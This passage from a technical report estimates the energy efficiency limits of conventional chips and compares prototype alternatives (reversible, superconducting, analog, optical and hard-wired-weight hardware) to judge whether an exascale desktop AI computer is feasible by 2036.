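The wire lengths are also based on the H100. Its power and clock speed imply the 240 nanometres of charged wire per transistor used above, which is five times the 48-nanometre gate pitch (the spacing between neighbouring transistors) of a recent process. This calculation assumes 1 volt and attributes all the chip's power to wires, but assuming 0.7 volts and half the power gives almost the same length. An industry roadmap projects a gate pitch of 38 nanometres by 2037, which at the same ratio gives 190 nanometres of wire per transistor.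 The lower limit is based on a hypothetical pitch of 2.5 nanometres, with transistor gates about as wide as one repeating unit of the silicon crystal.

The capacitance of wires per metre has not changed since at least 2007. Silicon dioxide, the usual insulator between wires, gives about four times the capacitance that a vacuum would, so better insulation can improve this at most fourfold. The optimistic estimate of a tenfold improvement would also require thinner or more widely spaced wires.

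Putting the middle of each range (on a logarithmic scale) into the formula shows how the terms compare:

- transistors: 1.7 × 10^-19 J × 300 = 0.052 femtojoules
- wires: 6.3 × 10^-11 F/m × 4.9 × 10^-8 m × 300 × (0.245 V)² = 0.055 femtojoules

The total of 0.107 femtojoules is equivalent to 9.3 × 10^15 FLOP/J.

To account for uncertainty, the researchers ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for every parameter and calculates the resulting efficiency. They drew values on a logarithmic scale, so a value between 30 and 300 switches was as likely as one between 300 and 3,000. They also allowed for correlations between parameters, since smaller transistors might use lower voltages, for example. They didn't know the strength or direction of these correlations, so they drew both at random.

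The geometric mean of the results is 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP/J in FP4, or 0.21 femtojoules per operation. This is half the efficiency calculated from the middle of each range, because in most draws one of the two terms is unusually large and makes up most of the sum. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five, so about two-thirds of the results should lie between 9 × 10^14 and 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/J.

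The paper has a few minor errors. It gives kT ln 2 as 4 × 10^-21 joules, which is the value of kT. It omits the logarithm from the formula for minimum voltage, although its answer of 36 millivolts is correct. Its table understates the best case for wires by a factor of ten, since its inputs give 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP/J. None of these errors should affect the simulation, which draws directly on the parameter ranges.

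### The ceiling in each number format

The model covers only 4-bit arithmetic. For wider formats, the paper assumes that the energy of the whole operation, like that of a multiplier, grows with the square of the bit width, so FP16 takes 16 times as much energy as FP4. Treating the simulation's results as a lognormal distribution gives the probability that the ceiling is high enough for each power budget.

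| Format | Ceiling (FLOP/J) | Power for one exaFLOP/s | Chance that 240 W is enough | 500 W | 1,600 W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 | 4.7 × 10^15 | 213 W | 53% | 70% | 89% |
| FP8 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 850 W | 22% | 37% | 65% |
| FP16 | 2.9 × 10^14 | 3.4 kW | 5% | 12% | 32% |
| FP64 | 1.8 × 10^13 | 54 kW | 0.04% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

If the model is right, an exascale desktop is probably possible in FP4 but almost certainly not in FP64, however long the industry works on it. The FP4 probability falls from 70% to 58% if the chip in a complete machine gets only 290 of the 500 watts, as the DGX Spark's division of power would suggest.

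Epoch AI estimates that efficiency could improve a further 50- to 1,000-fold, with a central estimate of 207. That estimate is measured from an H100 to the FP16 ceiling, so it is only coincidentally close to the 210-fold gain an exascale desktop needs, which is measured from a DGX Station to the FP4 target. In FP4, the ceiling is 500 times the Station's efficiency and about 240 times Rubin's.

### How far to trust the 70%

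These percentages depend on the ranges the researchers chose, and most of those ranges are well beyond what any chipmaker plans to build. The middle value for wire length, 49 nanometres, implies a gate pitch of about 10 nanometres, a quarter of the pitch at which shrinking is expected to stop, according to the roadmap.

The model also treats transistor energy and supply voltage as nearly independent, although both depend on the same gate. A transistor that uses 1.7 × 10^-19 joules to switch at 0.245 volts has a gate capacitance of 3 attofarads, a twentieth of what Mamaluy and colleagues calculated for a current device. If the simulation pairs the same switching energy with 0.6 volts, the capacitance must be more than a hundred times smaller than today's. The simulation doesn't check whether such a transistor could exist or run at a useful speed.

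With the roadmap's wire parameters for 2037 instead (no improvement in capacitance, a length of 190 nanometres and 0.6 volts), each wire takes 13.7 attojoules to charge. Half a femtojoule would then charge 36 wires and leave no energy for transistors. With 300 wires, the middle of the range, the wires alone would use 4.1 kilowatts at one exaFLOP/s.

The model includes only short wires inside the arithmetic circuits and omits main memory, which would draw 25 kilowatts at Rubin's ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth. It also omits the additions, which are half the arithmetic. A 32-bit adder has about 900 transistors, three times as many as the multiplier.

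Some of the model's errors make it too pessimistic. It assumes 4-bit integers, which need 16 one-bit products per multiplication, while FP4 needs only 4. It also excludes reversible logic, which recovers energy that ordinary circuits turn into heat. On balance, though, the model is too optimistic as a forecast. At the mean efficiency, an operation with 300 switches uses 0.7 attojoules for each switch and its wire together, less than twice the minimum that the transistor alone needs to switch reliably. The mean is therefore close to what perfect engineering could achieve, and the chance that conventional chips ever reach the 500-watt target in FP4 is probably well below 70%.

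### The industry roadmap

The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) describes what chip engineers from many companies expect to manufacture. IEEE's *More Moore* (2020), its chapter on conventional transistors, says the industry aims to cut switching energy by more than 30% with each new generation, but forecasts cuts of only 11% per generation from 2020 to 2034. Over six generations, that would roughly halve the energy.

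Shrinking a transistor no longer reduces its capacitance much. The gate sits beside the metal contacts that carry current in and out, and the capacitance between the gate and the contacts grows as they move closer together. This capacitance already exceeds the useful capacitance between the gate and the channel it controls. The roadmap projects that the gate pitch will stop shrinking at 38 nanometres and the channel length at about 12, because a smaller pitch would leave no room for the contacts. After 2031, it projects that chipmakers will add transistors by stacking circuits in layers.

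Stacking puts more heat in the same area without making each switch more efficient. IEEE forecasts that processors could still run at 2.9 gigahertz in 2034, but at only 0.8 gigahertz if power per unit area is not allowed to rise. With that limit, computing throughput would grow 3.8-fold over the six generations instead of 14-fold.

Frank and Edwards (2023), in *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, reach a similar conclusion from the 2022 edition of the roadmap. Michael Frank, of Sandia National Laboratories, works on reversible computing, so he has a professional interest in the limits of conventional chips. The talk shows signal energy falling by another factor of two on the roadmap, and perhaps by a further factor of four before thermal noise causes trouble. The energy of a typical logic signal would reach a minimum of about 0.2 femtojoules around 2030. An exascale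 desktop could then use only two or three signals per operation, too few for even the smallest multiplier.

The slides equate the practical limit for 8-bit arithmetic with the energy the brain uses per synaptic signal, which they estimate at 28.6 femtojoules. If an FP4 operation takes a quarter of that energy, an exaFLOP/s would need about 7 kilowatts, 34 times the power implied by Epoch AI's mean estimate.

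The two estimates differ mainly in how they treat the circuitry around each transistor. A signal in a real chip has to charge wires, stray capacitance and the inputs of several other gates, and Frank and Edwards put this overhead at 30 to 40 times the energy of the bare transistors. They assume it will stay roughly the same, while in Epoch AI's model it shrinks almost to nothing. Frank and Edwards's assumption seems more realistic for the next ten years, because the overhead comes from contacts and wires that improve little in the roadmap's projections.

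A roadmap is a forecast rather than a physical limit, so chips may improve more than projected. Ghani's essay lists several barriers that looked final until engineers overcame them, including gate insulation only a few atoms thick, which Intel replaced with a new material in 2007, and flat transistors, which it replaced with upright fins in 2011. But voltage, which matters most for energy per operation, fell slowly throughout these changes.

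Later estimates are not much more optimistic. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the floor for conventional chips at about 100 femtojoules per operation. It cites Epoch AI's paper among its sources, though that paper's mean estimate for FP4 is about 500 times lower. Rubin's 51 femtojoules per operation is already below the 100-femtojoule floor, so that floor can't apply to narrow formats. Mamaluy and colleagues estimate that a digital multiply-add takes 0.1 to 5 picojoules in logic alone, and that better transistors can't fix this because each multiply-add involves thousands of switching events and their wiring. Their lowest figure, 0.1 picojoules for an 8-bit multiply-add, is equivalent to about 12.5 femtojoules per FP4 operation.

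| Basis of the estimate | Energy per FP4 operation | Power for one exaFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer limit, 300 erasures | 0.0009 femtojoules | 0.9 W |
| Reliability floor, 300 switches | 0.12 | 124 W |
| Epoch AI's mean ceiling | 0.21 | 213 W |
| Desktop target | 0.5 | 500 W |
| Frank and Edwards' practical limit | 7 | 7 kW |
| Leanest digital logic, from Mamaluy and colleagues | 12.5 | 12.5 kW |
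| Today's transistors and wires, 300 switches | 19 | 19 kW |
| Rubin, whole chip at 1,800 W | 51 | 51 kW |

Better design of the whole machine also improves efficiency. Frank and Edwards compare Frontier with ASCI Red, the fastest supercomputer of 1997, and find that efficiency rose about 41,600-fold. They attribute a factor of 200 to transistors that use less energy to switch and a factor of 208 to better machine design. If switching energy only halves from here, design would have to provide nearly all of the gain an exascale desktop needs.

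### Lower voltage and more silicon

Designers can save energy with existing transistors by lowering the supply voltage and accepting slower operation. A transistor starts to conduct strongly at its threshold voltage, often around 0.3 volts. Lowering the supply voltage reduces speed only slightly when it is well above the threshold, but sharply when it is close. Below the threshold, very little current flows. Near-threshold operation uses a supply voltage just above the threshold, which achieves most of the energy savings without making the chip too slow to be useful. NVIDIA's test chip runs at 0.46 volts, partway toward the near-threshold range.

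Lowering the voltage too far wastes energy. Operations take longer at lower voltages, and transistors leak for as long as an operation lasts, so the extra leakage eventually outweighs the saving from the lower voltage. One study cited by *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* put the most efficient voltage for a 16-bit multiplier at around 0.2 volts.

Lowering the threshold voltage along with the supply voltage would keep the chip fast but make it leak more current. The paper leaves leakage out of its model because it calculates that 80 billion transistors of a low-leakage design would waste only a hundredth of a watt. It warns, however, that leakage is negligible only while supply voltages stay high enough. Reducing those transistors' threshold by 300 millivolts would multiply the leakage current by up to 100,000 and raise the waste to between 500 and 1,000 watts, which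 is at least the desktop's entire power budget.

Manufacturing variation is a further problem. No two transistors have exactly the same threshold voltage, and when they operate below it, a 30-millivolt difference in threshold can change the current threefold. Designers have to either set the clock slow enough for the slowest part of the chip or add circuits that detect and correct late signals.

Running chips more slowly also takes more silicon to reach the same total speed. At full speed, one exaFLOP/s takes 29 Rubin chips. Each has about 1,600 square millimetres of processor silicon, so together they cover 0.046 square metres, about as much as the wafer-sized chip from Cerebras. NVIDIA's test chip at its lowest voltage would need eleven times that area, the half square metre calculated earlier.

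Frank and Edwards used the roadmap to find the voltage that gives the most computation at each level of power per unit area. Their analysis suggests that with less power available, the best voltage falls to about half the threshold voltage, and the chip does up to 24.6 times as much work per joule as at the standard voltage. That gain appears at around 0.01 watts per square centimetre, the bottom of the range they studied, whereas an H100 runs at 86 watts per square centimetre.

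If the roadmap halves Rubin's energy per operation and very low voltage then cuts it by a factor of 24.6, each operation would use about one femtojoule. An exaFLOP/s would then draw roughly one kilowatt, which at 0.01 watts per square centimetre would have to be spread over 10 square metres.

| Design | Power for one exaFLOP/s | Silicon |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin at full speed | 51 kW | 0.046 m² |
| NVIDIA's test chip at 0.46 V, without memory | 10 kW | 0.5 m² |
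| End of the roadmap at half the threshold voltage | about 1 kW | about 10 m² |

The last row is very rough because it applies a saving calculated for logic circuits to a whole chip, including memory that lower logic voltages would not improve. Its power use fits the 1,600-watt budget but is still twice the central budget. The silicon would fill almost 150 standard wafers, the same area as about 13,000 H100s. Denser transistors could reduce that area, since IEEE expects a given circuit to shrink by 28% per generation, or about fivefold by 2034. Stacking the silicon in layers would make the machine compact, and the layers would be fairly easy to cool at such low power. But a factory would still have to make every layer, so a desktop that met the power budget this way would cost as much as a small data centre.

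## Prototypes of other computing technologies

### NVIDIA's test chip as a yardstick

Ordinary digital circuits are much more efficient in the laboratory than in products, so a new technology has to beat the laboratory circuits too. The best comparison is NVIDIA's low-voltage test chip for 4-bit arithmetic. *A 95.6-TOPS/W Deep Learning Inference Accelerator* reports the chip's efficiency as 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt (TOPS/W), or 9.56 × 10^13 operations per joule.

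The chip's headline efficiency of 95.6 TOPS/W was measured on one benchmark layer at 0.46 volts. When the chip ran a complete language model, BERT-Base, at its normal 0.67 volts, it reached 38.7 TOPS/W and lost 0.7% in accuracy. The first figure is 2.5 times the second, mostly because switching energy is 2.1 times as high at 0.67 volts. The rest of the difference is probably due to the choice of layer, since half of its inputs were zero.

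Even 38.7 TOPS/W is twice Rubin's FP4 rating, but the comparison favors the test chip. The test chip contains little besides 4-bit arithmetic circuits and a small memory, while Rubin also has to power eight stacks of DRAM, links to other chips and circuits for wider number formats. A research team can also run its chip slowly to save energy without paying for the extra silicon that a product would need to make up for the lost speed.

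Some of the test chip's methods have reached products. The Next Platform (2023) described how the chip preserves accuracy by giving each group of 64 numbers its own scaling factor, and predicted that NVIDIA would soon use this method in its products. NVFP4 now does much the same for each group of 16 numbers. The Next Platform also described the test chip as ten times as efficient as NVIDIA's products at the time, and the chip is about five times as efficient as Rubin.

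### Reversible and adiabatic logic

Adiabatic logic saves energy by charging wires gently. An ordinary circuit applies the full supply voltage from the start and turns half of CV² into heat as the wire charges. An adiabatic circuit raises the supply voltage slowly, and the wire's voltage keeps pace with it. If the rise takes a time T, a steady current of CV/T flows through the circuit's resistance R, and the heat produced is

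(CV/T)² × R × T = (RC/T) × CV²

If RC is 10 picoseconds and the voltage takes a nanosecond to rise, the loss is 1% of CV² instead of 50%. A rise ten times slower would cut it to 0.1%. When the supply voltage falls again, most of the charge flows back into the supply for reuse. *RENESIS* (Thornton, 2026) adds two losses that this formula leaves out, a fixed loss from imperfect switching and a leakage loss that grows with T and eventually outweighs the benefit of slowing down.

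To recover the charge, the circuit has to open the right path, which depends on whether the wire holds a 1 or a 0. A circuit that has erased that information can only dissipate the charge's energy as heat. Thornton points out that erasure therefore wastes the full switching energy, about a million times the Landauer limit. This is the practical reason to make adiabatic circuits logically reversible, so that their inputs can always be worked out from their outputs.

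A reversible computer gets rid of its intermediate results by running the calculation backwards after copying the answer. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), this "uncomputation" originally doubled the running time, but in 1989 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that a little extra memory could make it much faster. Engineers at MIT built prototype reversible chips in the 1990s. Michael Frank, whose estimates of the limits of conventional chips appear earlier in this report, joined them as a doctoral student and now works at the London company Vaire Computing.

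Vaire's first test chip, Ice River, recovers some of its energy. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, an ordinary circuit would use 1.41 times as much energy as the chip's adder and 1.77 times as much as a simple bank of capacitors. The adder therefore saves 29%, which matches the roughly 30% in Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Vaire's simulations had predicted a factor of two. The chip handles data at 500 megahertz and is made with an older 22-nanometre process.

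Frank says Vaire's chip is the first to combine reversible logic with an on-chip power supply that recycles the energy. This matters because a wasteful external supply could cancel the saving. But the published results are ratios, not operations per joule, and the circuits are very simple. Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe that the company had concentrated on the power supply and left the logic unoptimised.

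A 30% saving is small compared with the hundredfold gain needed to get from Rubin to an exascale desktop, and a full adiabatic processor would have other disadvantages. Most adiabatic designs carry each signal on two wires, which roughly doubles the number of transistors. They also charge every node in every cycle, whereas an ordinary circuit uses energy only on nodes that change. If a tenth of the nodes change in a typical cycle, an adiabatic circuit has to avoid at least 90% of the usual loss per node to use no more energy than an ordinary one.

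Slowing the clock would increase the savings, because halving the clock speed halves the energy per operation. Earley told FirstPrinciples that it cuts energy by a factor of four, but that is the reduction in power, and the chip also does half as much work. Suppose an adiabatic chip matched Rubin at full speed and its energy per operation then fell in proportion to its speed. It would have to run a hundred times slower to meet the 500-watt target, so an exaFLOP/s would take 2,900 chips instead of 29. Running chips at very low voltages also saves power at the expense of needing much more silicon.

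### Superconducting logic

Superconductors carry current without resistance, so moving a bit along a superconducting wire takes almost no energy. Superconducting circuits use Josephson junctions as switches, each made of two superconductors separated by a thin barrier. A junction lets current through freely up to a critical level, above which it emits a tiny voltage pulse. *The need for sustainable hardware*, from the Belgian chip research centre imec, gives the energy of a pulse as 2 × 10^-20 joules, about a two-thousandth of what a modern transistor uses to switch.

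The difficulty is that these circuits work at about 4 kelvin (-269°C), and removing heat at that temperature takes far more energy than the heat itself. Thermodynamics sets the minimum work for each joule removed:

(300 − 4) ÷ 4 = 74 joules

Radebaugh (2020), in *Review of Refrigeration Methods*, says the largest refrigeration plants reach about 35% of the ideal efficiency and small coolers under 1%. Small commercial coolers remove 0.1 to 1.5 watts at 4 kelvin and draw 1 to 12 kilowatts, or about 8,000 to 10,000 watts for every watt removed. Even the smallest of these coolers alone exceeds the 500-watt budget.

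imec has modelled a stack of 100 superconducting boards, the size of a shoebox, that would perform 20 exaFLOP/s in BF16 (a 16-bit format). It would produce one kilowatt of heat in the cold and use 500 kilowatts in all. This works out to 4 × 10^13 FLOP/J, 18 times Rubin's efficiency in FP16. imec advertises more than 100 TOPS/W, but its own numbers reach that level only if they count sparse FP8 operations.

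One exaFLOP/s of this design would release 50 watts of heat at cryogenic temperature, which seems physically reasonable. Kundu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024) use about 8,000 junctions for a BF16 multiply-add in *A System Level Performance Evaluation for Superconducting Digital Systems*. If every junction switched once, an exaFLOP/s would release 80 watts, so imec's figure implies that a little over half of them switch, which leaves no power for memory.

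A perfect refrigerator would need 3.7 kilowatts to remove those 50 watts, more than twice the largest desktop budget. Switching to FP4 might cut the heat to a quarter, but small coolers would still draw about 100 kilowatts, and even the most efficient large plants would draw about 2.6 kilowatts. An exascale computer using superconducting logic at 4 kelvin would therefore need too much power for an ordinary desk. imec envisions a cooler the size of three server racks and expects superconducting systems to beat conventional ones only at tens to hundreds of petaFLOP/s or more.

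Cooling also reduces the efficiency of smaller prototypes. *Programmable superconducting neuron with intrinsic in-memory computation and dual-timescale plasticity* (2026) rates a brain-inspired design at 9.3 × 10^13 synaptic operations per joule, excluding the energy used for cooling. Including 300 watts of cooling power for each watt of heat lowers this to 3.1 × 10^11, which is below the paper's figure for Tianjic, a conventional chip from 2020. The paper calls the 300-fold overhead deliberately exaggerated, but by Radebaugh's figures it is realistic only for a large plant. A small cooler would reduce the efficiency by another factor of about 27.

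The most complete superconducting processor described here is MANA, a 4-bit design with more than 20,000 junctions that combines superconductors with adiabatic switching. IEEE Spectrum's *Superconducting Microprocessors?* reports that it uses 80 times less energy than its semiconductor counterpart, even including the energy for cooling. The same article gives a speed of 2.5 gigahertz, but only for the execution units, which the team tested on a separate chip. The whole processor ran at 100 kilohertz, according to eeNews Europe's *First superconducting 4bit processor*.

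imec's system needs much denser circuits than anyone has made. Kundu and colleagues assume 400 million junctions per square centimetre. In September 2026 imec demonstrated 3.8 million, as Adhimi (2026) reports in *Imec scales NbTiN superconducting circuits to 30nm*. At 8,000 junctions each, a square centimetre would hold 475 multiply-add units instead of 50,000. The paper's model predicts that 64 superconducting processors would train language models 3.5 to 4.4 times as fast as 64 H100s, but it leaves power consumption to future work.

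The wires that connect the cold chips to the outside world carry heat inwards, and Joshi (2025) says in *Status and Outlook of Cryogenic Cooling for Compute* that this limits the power available for cold computing. Joshi, a programme manager at DARPA, also considers cooling ordinary chips to 77 kelvin with liquid nitrogen. In his example, the chips must become 45 times as efficient for the electricity savings to cover the cost of the nitrogen. He cites demonstrated gains of more than ten times.

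Using an electric cooler wouldn't save electricity either. At 77 kelvin, a good small cooler uses about 12 to 19 watts for each watt of heat it removes, so even if the chip did ten times as much computing per watt, the chip and cooler together would use more electricity than the chip alone did at room temperature for the same work.

### Analog arithmetic inside memory

Analog in-memory computing multiplies inputs by weights inside the memory that stores the weights, which avoids most of the energy used to fetch them. Each memory cell stores a weight as its electrical conductance, which is how easily it lets current through. When the chip applies an input as a voltage, the current through the cell equals the voltage times the conductance. The currents from all the cells in a column add up on a shared wire.

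The result is a current, but the next step usually needs a digital number. An analog-to-digital converter measures the current, and more precise measurements take more energy. In an array with 256 rows, each conversion covers 256 multiplications and 256 additions. To meet the target of half a femtojoule per operation, each conversion would have to use less than 0.26 picojoules, even if the array itself used no energy. Larger arrays spread the energy of each conversion over more operations, but small errors in the cells and wires also add up over more rows.

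IBM researchers tested a 64-core chip of this kind and published the results in *Nature Electronics* in 2023. It stores weights in a material whose conductance depends on how much of it has crystallised. With 8-bit inputs and outputs, the chip reached 9.76 TOPS/W in a fast mode and 2.48 TOPS/W in a more precise one. The higher figure nearly equals Rubin's FP8 rating, which is impressive for a chip made on a 14-nanometre process, but it is only 1/200 of the target.

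The chip also holds only about 4.2 million weights. A model with 100 billion weights would need some 24,000 of these chips, because reloading the arrays from ordinary memory would reintroduce the data transfers they are designed to avoid. Denser cells would reduce that number, but they would have to hold their conductances accurately for years.

### Optical processors

Light can carry a number through a circuit without charging any wires. An optical processor encodes inputs as the brightness of light beams and weights as the fraction of light that each element lets through. Detectors add the beams and turn the total into an electric current. The multiplication uses almost no energy, but the processor still needs energy to power its light source, convert numbers into light and back, and store the weights.

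The companies Lightmatter and Lightelligence published optical processors in *Nature* on the same day in April 2025, according to Science News' *New computer chips do math with light*. Lightmatter's processor has four optical cores, each of which multiplies its input by a 128-by-128 table of weights. It ran the image-recognition model ResNet and the language model BERT, so it is more than a single-component demonstration.

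Physics World reports that the photonic processor performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on 78 watts of electricity and 1.6 watts of light. It uses a block number format, in which a group of values shares an exponent. Dividing by the total of 79.6 watts gives 8.2 × 10^11 operations per joule, which is less than the H100's FP16 figure and 1/2,400 of the target. The true figure may be slightly lower, because lasers use several times more electricity than they emit as light.

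Larger optical cores would be more efficient, because the number of multiplications grows with the square of the core's width, while the number of converters grows only in proportion to the width. Lightmatter's researchers believe they could fit 512 by 512 units on one chip. If converters used all the power, quadrupling the width would make each operation four times as efficient, but a 600-fold gap would remain.

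Microsoft's analog optical computer avoids most of the conversions between analog and digital signals. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which tiny LEDs shine through a grid of pixels that stores the weights. Detectors collect the light, and analog electronics process the signals and send them back to the LEDs. Each trip around the loop takes about 20 nanoseconds. The machine reads out a digital answer only after the signals have settled.

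Repeating the loop also makes noise less harmful, because each pass pulls the signals back towards the same final state. But the method suits only models that reach their answers by applying the same weights repeatedly. Kalinin and colleagues note that some language models with billions of parameters work this way, though most current models don't.

The machine has 16 LEDs and 16 detectors, so it holds 256 weights at 9-bit precision. It can handle 4,096 weights by working through 16 small models in turn. In a test on handwritten digits, ordinary digital hardware first reduced each image from 784 numbers to 16 and later turned the machine's output into a choice of digit. These two steps used about 12,700 weights, 50 times as many as the optical part. The signals settled in about 180 nanoseconds, but the researchers sampled them for 6.4 microseconds to reduce noise, which made each answer about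 36 times slower.

Kalinin and colleagues project that a future version could reach 500 TOPS/W at 8-bit precision, which is a quarter of the target and the closest figure in this section. Reaching it would require integrating the optics and electronics much more tightly and scaling up from 256 weights to billions. Other recent optical hardware is similarly small in scale. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a processor that fits in a standard rack unit and has nine inputs and three outputs.

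*What is next for LLMs?*, a review of optical computing, concludes that the best optical systems are already orders of magnitude more energy-efficient than electronic ones. It compares them with a GPU at 0.63 trillion operations per joule and a Google chip at 0.2 trillion. Rubin is rated at 2.2 trillion in FP16 and 19 trillion in FP4, so the advantage over a current product is much smaller than claimed.

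### Chips that keep or hard-wire their weights

Digital chips can also avoid fetching weights from DRAM, without any new physics. IBM's NorthPole, described in *Science* in 2023, has 224 megabytes of memory among and beside its 256 cores and uses no external memory for weights. On the image-recognition model ResNet-50, it processed 25 times as many images per joule as an NVIDIA GPU made with a comparable manufacturing process.

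NorthPole is limited by its memory capacity, as is the wafer-sized chip from Cerebras. At four bits per weight, NorthPole's 224 megabytes can hold about 450 million weights, so a 100-billion-weight model would need more than 220 chips. IBM has spread a 3-billion-parameter language model over 16 of them.

Taalas, a Canadian start-up, saves space by building a language model's weights permanently into the circuit. A weight that never changes doesn't need a rewritable memory cell, so all of Llama 3.1 8B fits on the company's first chip, the HC1. Taalas announced the chip in February 2026 and says it generates about 17,000 tokens per second for a single user. At roughly 200 watts, it would use 0.012 joules per token. Reading the same model's weights from DRAM in 4-bit form would take 0.16 joules, about 14 times as much.

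Generating 17,000 tokens per second takes the HC1 only 2.7 × 10^14 operations per second, far below the 10^18 of an exascale desktop. Its efficiency is about 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule, which is less than a DGX Spark's rating. But the HC1 achieves that efficiency while generating text for one person, a task on which the Spark falls far short of its rating. Hard-wired weights could therefore greatly help bring capable AI to the desktop, while contributing almost nothing towards 10^18 FLOP/s.

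The drawback of a hard-wired model is that the owner can't replace it. Small open models have trailed the frontier by about a year, and a hard-wired one falls further behind the longer its owner keeps the chip. Large models would also need many chips. A trillion-parameter model would take 125 at 8 billion parameters per chip, although newer manufacturing processes could reduce the number.

### How the prototypes compare

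The table compares each machine's efficiency with the 2 × 10^15 operations per joule needed for an exaFLOP/s on 500 watts. It omits Ice River and NorthPole because their results are ratios to other chips.

| Hardware | Operations per joule | Precision | What the power covers | Basis | Gap to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA test chip, one layer | 9.6 × 10^13 | 4-bit | Chip at 0.46 V, no main memory | Measured | 21 times |
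| NVIDIA test chip, BERT-Base | 3.9 × 10^13 | 4-bit | Chip at 0.67 V, no main memory | Measured | 52 times |
| IBM 64-core analog chip | 9.8 × 10^12 | 8-bit inputs and outputs | Matrix arithmetic with converters | Measured | 200 times |
| Lightmatter optical processor | 8.2 × 10^11 | 16-bit block format | Processor and light | Measured | 2,400 times |
| Taalas HC1 | 1.4 × 10^12 | Mostly 3-bit weights | Whole card | Company's figures | 1,400 times |
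| Rubin | 1.9 × 10^13 | FP4 | Whole chip with memory | Rated | 100 times |
| imec superconducting system | 4 × 10^13 | BF16 | System with cooling | Model, unbuilt | 50 times |
| Microsoft analog optical computer | 5 × 10^14 | 8-bit | Future analog machine | Projection | 4 times |

Differences in precision substantially affect the comparison. If the energy of arithmetic fell fourfold with each halving of the bits, Lightmatter's processor would perform the equivalent of 1.3 × 10^13 4-bit operations per joule, close to Rubin. This adjustment favors Lightmatter, because the energy used by light sources and converters doesn't scale in the same way as that of digital multipliers. No alternative beats NVIDIA's test chip in measured efficiency.

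Bill Dally, who directs NVIDIA's research, is looking for further gains in digital silicon. In a 2023 keynote, he concentrated on the arithmetic, sparsity and data-movement methods covered earlier (Merritt, *Wide Horizons*). The measurements support that choice for now, since the alternatives are not yet competitive with what his laboratory has built.

These alternatives are early machines competing with conventional chips that have been refined for decades. IBM's analog chip and Ice River both use old manufacturing processes, and Vaire hardly tried to optimise its logic. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, told Science News that Vaire is "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. imec presents superconductors as a complement to conventional chips in selected applications, so they don't need to outperform those chips at every task. These are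 good reasons to continue the research, but a desktop in 2036 needs technology that factories can produce in volume by then.

### From prototype to product by 2036

How long a technology takes to reach the market depends heavily on whether existing factories can make it. Lightmatter presented Passage, which uses light to connect chips, in 2022 and showed production hardware in 2025, according to Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next*. Researchers at Berkeley demonstrated upright-fin transistors in the late 1990s, but Intel did not announce chips that used them until 2011 and began selling them in 2012. A new design on an established process could therefore plausibly take three years, and a new kind of device more than a decade.

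Superconducting systems are in the slower group. imec needs to fit about 100 times as many junctions into each square centimetre as it has so far. If density doubled every two years, as transistor density did for decades, that would take 13 years, or until 2039. A determined programme could get there sooner, because imec is using tools from conventional chipmaking. The resulting machine would still be suited to a data centre rather than a desktop.

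Optical processors could reach data centres by 2036, though Lightmatter, which has the best prototype, has other priorities. *A New Kind of Computer*, from Lightmatter, calls the processor a "look-ahead at what may come tomorrow" and says the company is committed to connecting chips. Microsoft's machine would need to be millions of times larger to hold even a small language model. Within ten years, a specialised version for optimisation problems seems more likely than one that runs a desktop assistant.

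Analog memory chips have better prospects in desktop computers, because they work at room temperature and IBM has already combined the memory cells with ordinary transistors. Running small models with fixed weights would be the natural first use. Large, frequently updated models would be much harder to run. No measurements so far suggest a hundredfold advantage over digital chips.

Reversible chips can use standard factories, so manufacturing isn't their main obstacle. FirstPrinciples reports that Vaire hopes for a competitive chip by 2027 or 2028, and puts the theoretical gain at up to 4,000 times. Vaire also says it believes all computation will be reversible in 15 years. The only gain it has published for a logic circuit is the adder's 1.41 times.

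Design software is another obstacle, since engineers still lay out most adiabatic circuits by hand. Thornton's program converts ordinary circuits automatically, but he has tested it only on small ones. He expects adiabatic logic to suit repetitive calculations, such as the arithmetic in accelerators, rather than general-purpose processors. A specialised product is plausible in the early 2030s, but it is implausible that adiabatic logic will offer a hundredfold saving at an affordable size by 2036.

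Chips with on-chip or hard-wired weights are the most likely to be available, because they are ordinary digital chips and companies have already made them. Their success on the desktop depends on whether people will buy a chip that runs only one model. People would accept that more readily if models improved more slowly, or if the chip were cheap enough to replace every year.

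## Manufacturers' roadmaps and projections to 2036

If no alternative technology is ready in time, an exascale desktop in 2036 will have to use ordinary digital chips. The companies that make these chips have published plans for about the next four years, which can be used to estimate how efficient the chips will be in 2036.

### TSMC's processes up to 2029

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for NVIDIA, AMD and Apple, names its manufacturing processes after lengths. N3 is 3 nanometres, N2 is 2, and A16 is 16 ångströms, or 1.6 nanometres, although no part of the transistor is that small. Rubin uses a version of N3. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) lists the power savings TSMC has announced for later processes. A chip that does the same work on 25% less power does 1 ÷ 0.75 = 1.33 times as much work per joule, and the table converts the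 other savings the same way.

| Process | Compared with | Power saved at the same speed | Work per joule | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A16 | N2P | 15 to 20% | 1.18 to 1.25 times | 2027 |
| N2U | N2P | 8 to 10% | 1.09 to 1.11 times | 2028 |
| A14 | N2 | 25 to 30% | 1.33 to 1.43 times | 2028 |
| A13 | A14 | about 5% | 1.05 times | 2029 |
| A12 | A16 | not announced | – | 2029 |

TSMC plans a new process for phones and PCs every year, but only one every two years for AI chips. The AI processes, A16 and A12, deliver power through the back of the chip, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front.

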